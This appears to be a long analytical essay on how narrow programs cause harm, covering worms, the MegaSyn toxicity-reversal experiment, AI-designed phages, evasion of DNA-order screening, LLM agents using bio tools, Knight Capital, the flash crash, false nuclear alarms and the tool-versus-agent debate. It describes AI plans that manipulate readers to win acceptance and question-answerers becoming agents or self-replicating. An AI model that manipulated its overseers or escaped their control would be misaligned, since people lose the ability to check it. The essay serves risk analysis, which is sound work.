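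Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that the White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and some of its port terminals could not process containers for days.

NotPetya did this damage by disabling computers that people relied on, not through anything it computed, and the amount of damage depended on what those computers had been used for. It gained no computing power, because a machine with a scrambled disk is as useless to the attacker as to its owner. An attacker who wanted computing power would have left the machines running. The machine in Minsky's story also does harm by taking what people need, but on a far larger scale. Conficker held millions of working computers for years, but its author could not direct them, so it did much less harm than people had feared.

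### What limited them

A standard simple model of a worm's growth is

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N),

where I is the number of infected machines, N is the number the worm is able to infect, and b is the rate at which an infected machine would infect others if all of them were still vulnerable. At first the infection grows exponentially. Growth slows as the worm runs out of new targets, and it stops at N. More efficient code raises b, which only gets the worm to N sooner. To raise N, someone has to supply another way in, and every patch lowers it. The model leaves out machines that owners clean, which would bring the total down further.

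The Mirai botnet at first doubled in size about every 75 minutes, then levelled off for weeks at a few hundred thousand devices. It peaked at 600,000 after someone added a method for exploiting a flaw in home routers. Deutsche Telekom patched its routers soon afterwards, and the total fell. Antonakakis and colleagues found that infections on Telefónica Colombia's network dropped from about 39,000 to about 600 between September and February, which suggests that the operator had intervened. Restarting a device removed the infection, although the device could catch it again if its password hadn't been changed.

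Defenders could also cut a botnet off from its operator, as they did with Conficker. The program stayed on the computers, but it could not devise a new use for them or a new way to receive orders. Conficker's methods changed with each of its five versions, and its author made those changes.

| | Gain | Options | Channel | Persistence | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | None; Morris told it to spread | Four ways in | Direct | Days on most sites | Accidental overload |
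| Conficker | Only for its author | New methods with each version | Direct, but orders mostly blocked | Years | Little |
| Mirai | Bigger attacks for its operators | A list of logins, later other flaws | Direct | Months, despite restarts | Floods of traffic |
| Mining malware | More coins for its operators | Whatever its authors supply | Direct | Often months | Theft of electricity and computer time |
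| NotPetya | None | A few fixed methods | Direct | Short; it disabled its hosts | Over $10 billion in damage |

All five programs had a channel, since they could act on other computers without anyone's approval. None had a gain in the strict sense, because none had a score that rose with more compute and so favoured spreading. They spread because a person had instructed them to. Persistence was surprisingly easy, requiring only a program that kept trying and owners who put off patching.

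### Whose agency?

One could object that these cases aren't evidence of what software might do, because the agency was human. Morris chose the target, found the flaws and wrote the program, and the worm followed his instructions. On this view, a worm is like a burglar's tool that works at a distance, and it belongs in the same category as the misuse of AI by people.

The Morris worm made more copies of itself than Morris intended. A Cornell commission concluded that he probably meant the worm to spread widely, but found no evidence that he meant it to replicate uncontrollably (Comer, 1989, *a nice summary of the Cornell report*). Morris testified that it spread far faster than he expected, but this is weaker evidence because he was on trial. The worm's design is more convincing, because he had tried to limit it to one copy per machine and keep it hidden, and the extra copies exposed it within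 hours.

The Second Circuit still upheld Morris's conviction, ruling that the law required him to have intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. He was therefore responsible for a program he could not control. The objection is about responsibility, but knowing who was to blame did not help anyone stop the worm that night.

But the worm exceeded his intention only by making far too many copies of itself. It spread by the four methods he had given it, and when administrators closed those routes it did not develop a fifth. It did not produce even an obvious variation on one of the four. Its attack through the user-lookup program worked on one make of computer but merely crashed the program on another that had the same error. The worm kept repeating the failed attack on those machines, although Spafford notes that a programmer could have written the missing code within hours.

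A system that could have written that code itself would have a much higher N, and defenders could not work out its limits by taking the program apart. Researchers have begun testing whether language models can copy themselves by breaking into machines in this way. The theorem prover cannot do this on its own. If someone attached a worm to it, it might spread well beyond what that person intended, but only through security holes that person knew about.

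## A drug-design model asked for poisons

Worms are dangerous mostly because they act directly on other people's computers. A drug-design program cannot do this. It can describe a deadly substance, but a person has to make and use the substance before it poisons anyone.

In 2020 a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, tested such misuse with MegaSyn, the company's software for proposing new molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they left it running overnight on a 2015 Mac. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including a notorious nerve agent and other known chemical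 weapons. Urbina, Ekins and two experts on weapons policy published the result in 2022 as a warning.

### What a change of sign does

Software of this kind has two main parts. The generator, a neural network trained on a large collection of known molecules, proposes plausible new ones. The scoring function rates each proposal using separate models that predict properties such as how strongly the molecule would act on a chosen protein in the body and how poisonous it would be. The software repeats this process, steering the generator towards molecules that score well.

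In a very simplified form, the score of a molecule m is

s(m) = A(m) − T(m),

where A is the predicted useful activity and T the predicted toxicity, each between 0 and 1. Suppose one molecule has an activity of 0.8 and a toxicity of 0.1, and another has 0.7 and 0.9. They score 0.7 and −0.2, so the software prefers the first. Urbina and Ekins in effect changed the minus to a plus. The scores become 0.9 and 1.6, and the software now prefers the second. Nothing else has to change. A company that gets better at predicting which molecules are poisonous, in order to avoid them, also gets better at finding them.

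Like the theorem prover, MegaSyn can return only what it searches over. It returns molecules whether its score penalizes or rewards toxicity. Its output changed that night because the people running it asked for poisons, not because it turned against anyone. It has no representation of the people who might take a drug or a poison.

### Predicted poisons and real ones

The 40,000 is a count of predictions, because nobody made or tested any of the molecules. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a reply to commentators, Ekins calls the work "incredibly preliminary" and says the company had not looked into whether the new molecules could be made.

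Many of those predictions may well have been wrong. A toxicity model is most reliable for molecules similar to those it was trained on, and the new molecules were quite different. Choosing the highest-scoring molecules also tends to select ones whose toxicity the model overestimated.

The known weapons are better evidence, because nobody doubts that they are toxic. Ekins points out in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the training data had not included them, and he regards their reappearance as validation. It does suggest that the search had reached a dangerous region of chemical space. But the researchers had steered it towards compounds like one particular nerve agent, and the company had already used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same protein. A handful of known weapons is also little evidence of how many of the other candidates were poisonous.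 *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, gives a roughly fair account of the finding: the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such software and how much it then produces, but left the toxicity of the new structures unknown.

Some critics thought even this was not very alarming. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought new regulation could be premature. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agrees that the reversal works but calls it obvious to anyone in the field, and estimates that it would take a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. He doubts the later steps, because the models cannot reliably predict whether a molecule could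 be manufactured at a reasonable cost, and a weapon has to meet many requirements besides toxicity. He adds that existing nerve agents are already lethal enough for anyone who wants one. He accepts that an agent outside existing controls would be attractive, but does not think the models of 2022 helped with that.

Ekins answered the complaint that his company had made none of the molecules by saying that it had stopped there deliberately. Other people have the same public data, open-source software and ordinary computers, and some of them might not stop. He adds that people emailed the company to ask for the molecules, which it would never share. He has since become less sure about the project. In his later slides, he recommends keeping "a human in the loop" and asks whether the work should have been done at all.

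Von Csefalvay is probably right that design is not the obstacle to making chemical weapons. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* sorts potential users by their resources. A layperson lacks a sophisticated understanding of chemical synthesis, while a state may be able to build its own models whatever restrictions others adopt. Between them are committed groups with some equipment and knowledge, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Chemists had known about that agent for decades, so the cult did not need a program that invents new ones.

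### Designs that worked

Biological designs by AI have since been built and tested, which MegaSyn's never were. In August 2026, King, Driscoll and colleagues reported in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had built AI-designed viruses and that some of them worked. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on DNA much as a chatbot is trained on text. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, and were based on a well-studied phage with only 11 genes. Even a genome that small is hard to design, because a single mutation can disable it.

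The models needed help from the researchers, who trained them further on about 15,000 related genomes, prompted them with the first few letters of the desired sequence, and filtered the results. None of six standard programs could find all 11 genes in the natural phage, so the team wrote its own. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that puts the number of designs at about 700,000. The researchers picked 285, had the DNA made, and put it into bacteria. Sixteen of them, about one in eighteen, produced working phages. A mixture of the new phages quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the original phage, which a similar mixture of natural phages could not do.

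One in eighteen is a high rate for complete genomes, and it makes the objection that designs stay on paper much weaker for biology than it was for chemistry. Unlike poisons, viruses also multiply, so a small quantity can have a large effect. But a phage that infects one harmless strain of bacteria is still far from a virus that infects people. Brian Hie, who led the work, told Stanford University (2026) that his biggest open questions were how to get more genetic novelty and more control over the outcome.

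### Screening orders for DNA

Designers usually have to order the DNA for a sequence from a company that makes it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. A design program can weaken this check by proposing a protein that has an unfamiliar sequence but might still work like a dangerous one.

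In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reports. Thousands got through. The team then worked with the suppliers on updated software, which caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec.

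The fix is an improvement, but a 3% miss rate matters if someone can keep submitting new variants. As with MegaSyn, the threat is partly hypothetical, because nobody made the proteins and many might not have worked. The updated software looks for altered versions of known dangerous proteins, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it would be harder to predict which entirely new proteins are dangerous.

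### Agents that run the design tools

Most biological design tools are awkward to use. Users have to find the right program, format the data, choose settings and deal with errors, which has kept many non-experts out. A language model with tools could do these jobs for them, much as the chatbot in the opening comparison could install and run a theorem prover, while relying on the narrow model for the biological skill.

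Lee, Worland and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested seven LLM agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). Many scored about 80% when asked which program performs a given function. They did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out which function it needed. The agents could often run two design and prediction programs on simple tasks, but most were inconsistent, and many of the failures came from mishandled data or trouble working unsupervised. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. The strongest commercial models often refused or were blocked by a filter, especially when a task involved viral proteins.

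All of this took place on computers, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether any of the resulting proteins would function. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports a similar pattern from its own tests, in which agents used protein design tools effectively but inconsistently. A patient user can partly make up for this by running the agent again, but they need to recognise a good result, and a novice may not be able to.

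### Novices in a real laboratory

The best public evidence on whether chatbots help novices with the physical work is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had access to a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Seventy-six participants could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off.

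Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models gave no significant benefit on any single task, although people with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. People with models also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

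So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but makes a very large one unlikely.

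The limit applies to those models and users. Every model in the trial is now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The models often gave wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task, and newer software makes fewer such mistakes. Better text may help less with manual skills, which people seem to learn more easily from a video. We also learn little from the trial about experts, who can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. But participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, so a real project would have been harder.

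The models of 2025 did extremely well on biology questions but gave little practical help in the laboratory. That is a reason to distrust written tests as a measure of practical help from later models too. A newer model might do much better in the laboratory, but finding out would take another trial.

### Harm through human hands

More computing power would have added little to the danger in any of these cases. MegaSyn needed only an old Mac and had no way to acquire more computers. Its 40,000 candidates were already far more than a small company could make and test. In the phage study, researchers tested about one design in every 2,500. Faster computers might have helped them filter the designs, but laboratory capacity limited how many they could test.

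A design model depends on somebody to choose a candidate, obtain materials, make it and release it, unlike a program whose output takes effect with no person in between. This gives other people several chances to intervene, and Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* mentions safeguards at points from the AI model itself to the monitoring of outbreaks. Urbina and Ekins also acted as a safeguard by choosing not to go further when they could have.

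That safeguard disappears when the user intends harm, and suppliers, colleagues or the authorities would then have to notice. SecureBio finds that agents can increasingly carry out parts of laboratory experiments as well as design work. An agent that ordered its own DNA and ran its own equipment would involve fewer people who might notice or refuse, though someone would still have to give it the aim, the money and access to a laboratory.

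## Narrow programs wired to markets and nuclear warning

The drug-design model could not hurt anyone until people made its molecules. Companies and armed forces have connected other narrow programs much more directly to the world. Some buy and sell shares without human approval, and others send military commanders warnings of incoming missiles. Most are far simpler than a drug-design model, so their failures are a good test of how much harm a program can do with a lot of authority and almost no intelligence.

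### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs ran out of control for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, reconstructs what happened in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

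The program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A customer who wanted 1,000 shares might get them in ten lots of 100. An old feature called Power Peg did this, using a counter to stop buying once it reached 1,000. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of SMARS, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, it would keep buying after the customer had all 1,000 shares.

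In July 2012 Knight began installing new software on the eight servers that ran SMARS. It reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg.

That day 212 customer orders set off more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

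Knight had several chances to prevent this or cut it short. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not set them up as alerts. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the positions would have passed that limit in about a second, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the account filling up but could not quickly tell why. Knight also had no procedure for halting SMARS, so its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, and Power Peg started on those too.

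SMARS therefore acquired billions of dollars' worth of assets and kept trading during an attempt to fix it, though nothing in its code represented wealth or resistance to being fixed. It resembles the autoscaler that keeps renting machines for a prover with no time limit. More intelligence would probably have made SMARS safer. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not send that information to SMARS.

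### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen, though no program malfunctioned so plainly that day. Most later accounts start from the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's sequence of events at length.

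Traders were already nervous that day. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to offset the risk on shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however long it took.

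This rule is cautious when high trading volume means many buyers, as it usually does, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The regulators found that fast trading programs were buying contracts and reselling them to one another within seconds. In one 14-second period, they traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

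A simple model shows how strong this feedback could be. Suppose that other trading comes to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times in all. Total volume V then settles where

V = B + 0.09mV, so V = B / (1 − 0.09m).

Let B be 10,000. If each contract changes hands once, V is about 11,000 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each changes hands six times, V is about 21,700 and the program sells about 1,960 a minute. If each changes hands twelve times, 0.09m is greater than 1 and the volume never settles. The real market was far messier, but there too the program's selling rate depended partly on trading that its own sales had caused.

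By 2:45:28, orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each of these sales can push the price down to the next trader's level. The Chicago exchange had an automatic safeguard against such a cascade. When the next orders would have moved the price by more than six index points, it stopped all trades for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. Trading then restarted with an auction, and prices steadied and began to climb.

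The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the rest while prices were rising. The pause gave other traders time to come back and buy, but it did not stop the program that the regulators thought had set off the crash.

Shares took longer to settle. For some companies, almost the only offers left were at placeholder prices at which nobody had expected to trade. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, in a different paper also titled *The Flash Crash*). The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before.

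### Who or what caused it

Waddell & Reed disputed the blame. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it said its sales made up only 1% of the day's E-mini trading and that it was probably one of 250 firms in the market during the sell-off. The statement is accurate but a weak defence, because how much the market could absorb in a quarter of an hour matters more than the day's total. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally buy from sellers and resell soon afterwards never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the company wanted to sell.

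They also found that the fastest of these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices collapsed. This is not very comforting, since it means that ordinary behaviour was enough to produce the crash once the selling was heavy enough.

Five years later, the US government also accused a person of contributing to the conditions behind the crash. According to CFTC (2015), Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London, had used "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to mislead other traders. CFTC (2016) announced a settlement in which he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped prosecutors identify other cheats.

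Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, although he was manipulating the market that day. They examined every order at intervals of a thousandth of a second and found that sell orders like his, some distance from the current price, had almost no effect on later prices. They agree with the regulators' first explanation, that one very large, badly executed sale in an unsettled market caused the crash, but they admit that nobody can rule out that some program reacted to Sarao's orders.

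Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the pause caused the recovery. During the crash, reports of some trades in a major share fund reached the market with growing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust their data again. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. The pause is still the better-supported explanation, but the episode is weaker evidence for automatic brakes than people often suppose.

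### Five false missile warnings

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a massive Soviet strike because a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles approaching from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had picked up nothing. Satellites had detected no launches either. Officers noticed such discrepancies within a minute and dismissed the warning in less than six minutes. By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the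 president was not aboard.

The next three alarms came from a faulty part that cost 46 cents. A small computer at NORAD regularly sent other command centres the number of missiles detected, which was normally a row of zeros. The computer began inserting 2s at random. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, lists the results. On 28 May 1980 Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, saw reports of 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and another centre saw reports of 9,000. On 3 June SAC's screen showed 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020. In less than two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, and the alert lasted about half an hour. Engineers installed a software fix meant to catch the error, but it failed to do so when the error recurred on 6 June,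 and SAC gave its crews the same order.

One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, heard in a 3 a.m. call that about 250 missiles were coming, and in a second call that the number was 2,200. He was convinced the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to phone Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball (2019) to June 1980. June fits better because the November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

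The fifth alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty near Moscow, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL. He reported a false alarm instead. Physics Today reports that he did so because a real first strike would have involved a barrage of missiles rather than five, he did not much trust the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

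### If the computer could launch

Suppose someone had connected SAC's display to its missiles with a one-line rule: launch if the screen shows more than 100 incoming missiles for a full minute. That program would be much simpler than SMARS. It would probably have launched the missiles in November 1979 because of a test scenario, and again on 3 June 1980 because of a 46-cent chip, if it was still operating. Either launch would have killed tens of millions of people.

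A defender of automation could say this rule is a straw man. The officers caught the American errors mainly by comparing the display with the sensors, and a program can make that comparison too. None of the five cases would have triggered a rule that required satellites and radar to agree.

This is a fair point, and it means that people did not succeed here through some special gift of judgment. But a programmer has to think of each check in advance. Comparing the display with its own sensor would have caught the faulty chip but not Petrov's alarm, where the sensor itself was wrong. In 1960 a radar in Greenland had reported an attack after picking up echoes from the moon. Even a good check lets something through eventually. If a fraction q of false alarms gets past it, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in n alarms is

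1 − (1 − q)^n,

assuming that the alarms are independent. With q at 1% and 40 alarms, that is 33%.

People also have a q, and nobody knows its value. Five alarms without a launch are weak evidence that it is low, because officers who got one alarm in ten wrong would still have a 59% chance of getting all five right. Brown told Carter in 1980 that "human safeguards" left no chance of any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if there had been a crisis, the same officers might have launched the bombers or done worse.

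Reporters at the time also asked about a danger similar to the feedback in the flash crash. Soviet warning systems might detect the American bombers getting ready, and Soviet forces might then go on alert, which American systems would detect in turn. A US official would not promise that this couldn't happen and said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the rest of the missile force. The officers still had to act, but they were a weak safeguard because by then they would have had signals that their government was probably dead.

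### Promises of human control

No nuclear state says it wants a computer to decide on a launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision itself. Russia joined neither statement. A law passed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision.

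Later events have been less encouraging. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to Perimeter by its nickname, "Dead Hand", during a public quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by ordering two submarines to move. Late that year the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, but the United States and Russia voted against it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had no rules on automation, but it was also the last treaty under which either country had agreed to let the other inspect its weapons. At a conference on military AI in Spain that month, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not.

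These promises are hard to verify, because a launch system that waits for a person's approval looks much like one that doesn't from the outside. The American and Chinese statement also covers only the last step. An officer with five minutes, one screen and a confident AI-written summary would formally be in control but have little basis for refusing. Petrov and the American officers could check a second source of information. If both sources fed into the same AI system, a single error could corrupt both, so keeping them separate may matter as much as requiring a person to approve a launch.

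### What limits the harm

For a failure that does damage at a steady rate, the total is roughly

H = min(rt, L),

where r is the damage per minute, t is the time until something stops the program, and L is the most it can do through its existing connections. At Knight, r was about $10 million and t was 45. A working limit on the account would have made t close to zero, and SMARS would then have cost the firm very little without being any cleverer. For a missile launch t hardly matters, since nobody can recall a missile in flight, and L is enormous.

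The formula does not include intelligence. A clever program might raise all three quantities by itself, but people can also set them high for a very stupid one by giving it speed, authority and no off switch. This is the best argument that catastrophe does not require an agent. Some people extend it to deliberate misuse, arguing that a powerful program can supply everything else if a person supplies the plan and the judgment.

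Carlsmith replies that such systems can do only as much harm as the power they already have allows, which is correct but incomplete. SMARS could only trade shares. It did not open an account with another broker when its owners tried to stop it, and the E-mini selling program did nothing to get around the five-second pause. In principle, an engineer can list such a program's connections and cut the dangerous ones.

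In practice, owners often don't know the list. Knight did not know that it was still running Power Peg. Waddell & Reed knew what its own program would do, but neither it nor any other single firm could have known how every other program in the market would respond. So L exists, but its size may become clear only during the failure. For nuclear weapons, L stays low only as long as governments keep people between the warning and the launch.

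None of these programs needed more computing power to be dangerous, and none could have used its access to get more. They therefore don't fit the story of the theorem prover well, but they do show that narrow systems can do serious harm. They also differ from a chatbot with tools in a way that matters for prevention, because somebody had to give SMARS its access to the exchanges, while an agent can sometimes gain access that nobody gave it.

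## A question-answering system whose answer is a program to run

The simplest way to keep a capable program away from stock exchanges, missiles and rented computers is to let it only answer questions. People then decide what to do with the answers. This works well for a theorem prover, because nobody can do much damage with a proof. A more general system can answer with a plan, or with a program that somebody only has to run.

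### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for AI that only advises in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He complained that the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A reader reposted this part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

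On Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Tricking the driver would not raise a route's score, which depends on the route and not on whether anyone takes it.

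Karnofsky thought this could also work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work. He expected AGI to take this form by default, because practically all software can run as a tool. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting some. If programmers used it to improve itself, they could make the process stop after a set number of rounds. He accepted that somebody might build an agent to gain power, but thought such a person would be ignoring ordinary caution and would probably ignore any theory of safe AI too.

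Unlike the theorem prover, a general tool of this kind can evaluate plans for getting more computers, because it can evaluate plans for almost anything. Its safety therefore depends on having no channel through which to act on the world itself. One commenter on the repost imagined a user asking such a tool for peace on earth. The tool reports its best action and invites the user to press Enter. Two years later only crickets can be heard, apparently because no people are left.

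### Plans that people cannot check

Yudkowsky soon replied. He disputed the claim about software, pointing out that a car's stability control corrects the car without waiting for the driver's approval. His more important argument was that people may be unable to check what a tool displays. A chess computer can recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation comes from a search through billions of positions. A tool asked to cure cancer might return a DNA sequence, and its users might have no way to confirm that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. They could demand plans that people understand, but then the program would choose plans partly for their effect on the reader.

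Let V(a) be the value of the outcome if people carry out plan a, and q(a) the chance that they do so after reading it. A route planner picks the plan with the highest V(a). If a rejected plan is worth nothing, a program whose score depends on what happens after it answers picks the plan with the highest q(a)V(a). Suppose one plan is worth 10 but readers would accept it only 20% of the time, and another is worth 6 and they would accept it 90% of the time. The route planner would pick the first plan, but the program would pick the second, because 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 is more than 0.2 × 10 = 2. The program would also favour a misleading summary over an honest one whenever the misleading one raises q.

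Programmers can avoid this by scoring plans on V alone, as Karnofsky intended. But Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that a superintelligent tool would still be dangerous. Its best plan would be a long series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, rather than an explicit instruction to "kill all humans". Readers would depend on the program's own summary of what the steps would do. People could not easily train it to write better summaries, because they would have to know what the plan really did to grade one.

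Armstrong also noticed that a plan can use any resource its users have, including the tool itself. High-scoring plans would therefore tend to involve consulting the tool again or removing its restrictions. The same applies to computers. If a plan works better with ten thousand more machines, the version that obtains them scores higher under V, even if the program doesn't want anything.

A good counter-reply is that these arguments cover only some tools. A route planner searches a map of roads, and one reader of Yudkowsky's reply saw no hidden dangers in that kind of search. Commenters on *Tools versus agents* also objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque program. One wrote that nobody inspects every number in a spam filter, but people understand how the filter works and what to adjust. Another answered that most other methods are harder to understand, and today's language models are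 much harder still.

One commenter proposed a mathematical oracle much like the theorem prover in this comparison. It would know a set of axioms, a statement to prove, its idealised computing environment and its own source code, and it would return to its starting state after every problem. However intelligent it became, it could work out almost nothing about the outside world. A second commenter replied that such a system would become interesting only when someone added physics, and potentially very dangerous once it knew enough specifics about the Earth and people.

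The counter-reply therefore protects narrow tools quite well, but it does little for Karnofsky's proposal, which was about AGI.

### A planner that does not care what is real

Yudkowsky and Ngo returned to the question in September 2021, in an exchange that the blogger Scott Alexander later summarised. Ngo imagined a system that takes a situation, real or imaginary, and a goal, and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. In Alexander's illustration, the system would work out how to defeat Voldemort the same way it would work out how to end world hunger. It would have no stake in the actual world and no means of acting on it.

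Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer. But he thought the danger came from the planning, while people were looking for it in whether the system cares about reality. He argued that anyone could describe the actual world to the system as another hypothetical case, and the same system, unchanged, would return plans that work in the actual world. The exchange's moderator expected some readers to object that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that only one line of code separated such a planner from a system that acts.

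Alexander considered the extreme case of a text predictor that is never wrong. Someone describes the present state of the world and asks it to continue a story about what a malevolent superintelligence did next. A perfect continuation would be a workable plan, and anyone who connected it to machinery would have built the malevolent superintelligence. Real predictors are far from perfect, so this proves little about them. Alexander became convinced that question-answering systems could become agents by accident, but he couldn't say whether the chance was 50% or 99%. He also found it reassuring that the predictor, unlike an AI that wants to escape, is not trying to add the missing line.

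### The paperclip script

Alexander's summary prompted *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a story by a writer who goes by Veedrac. In it, a text predictor does write the missing line, for an innocent reason.

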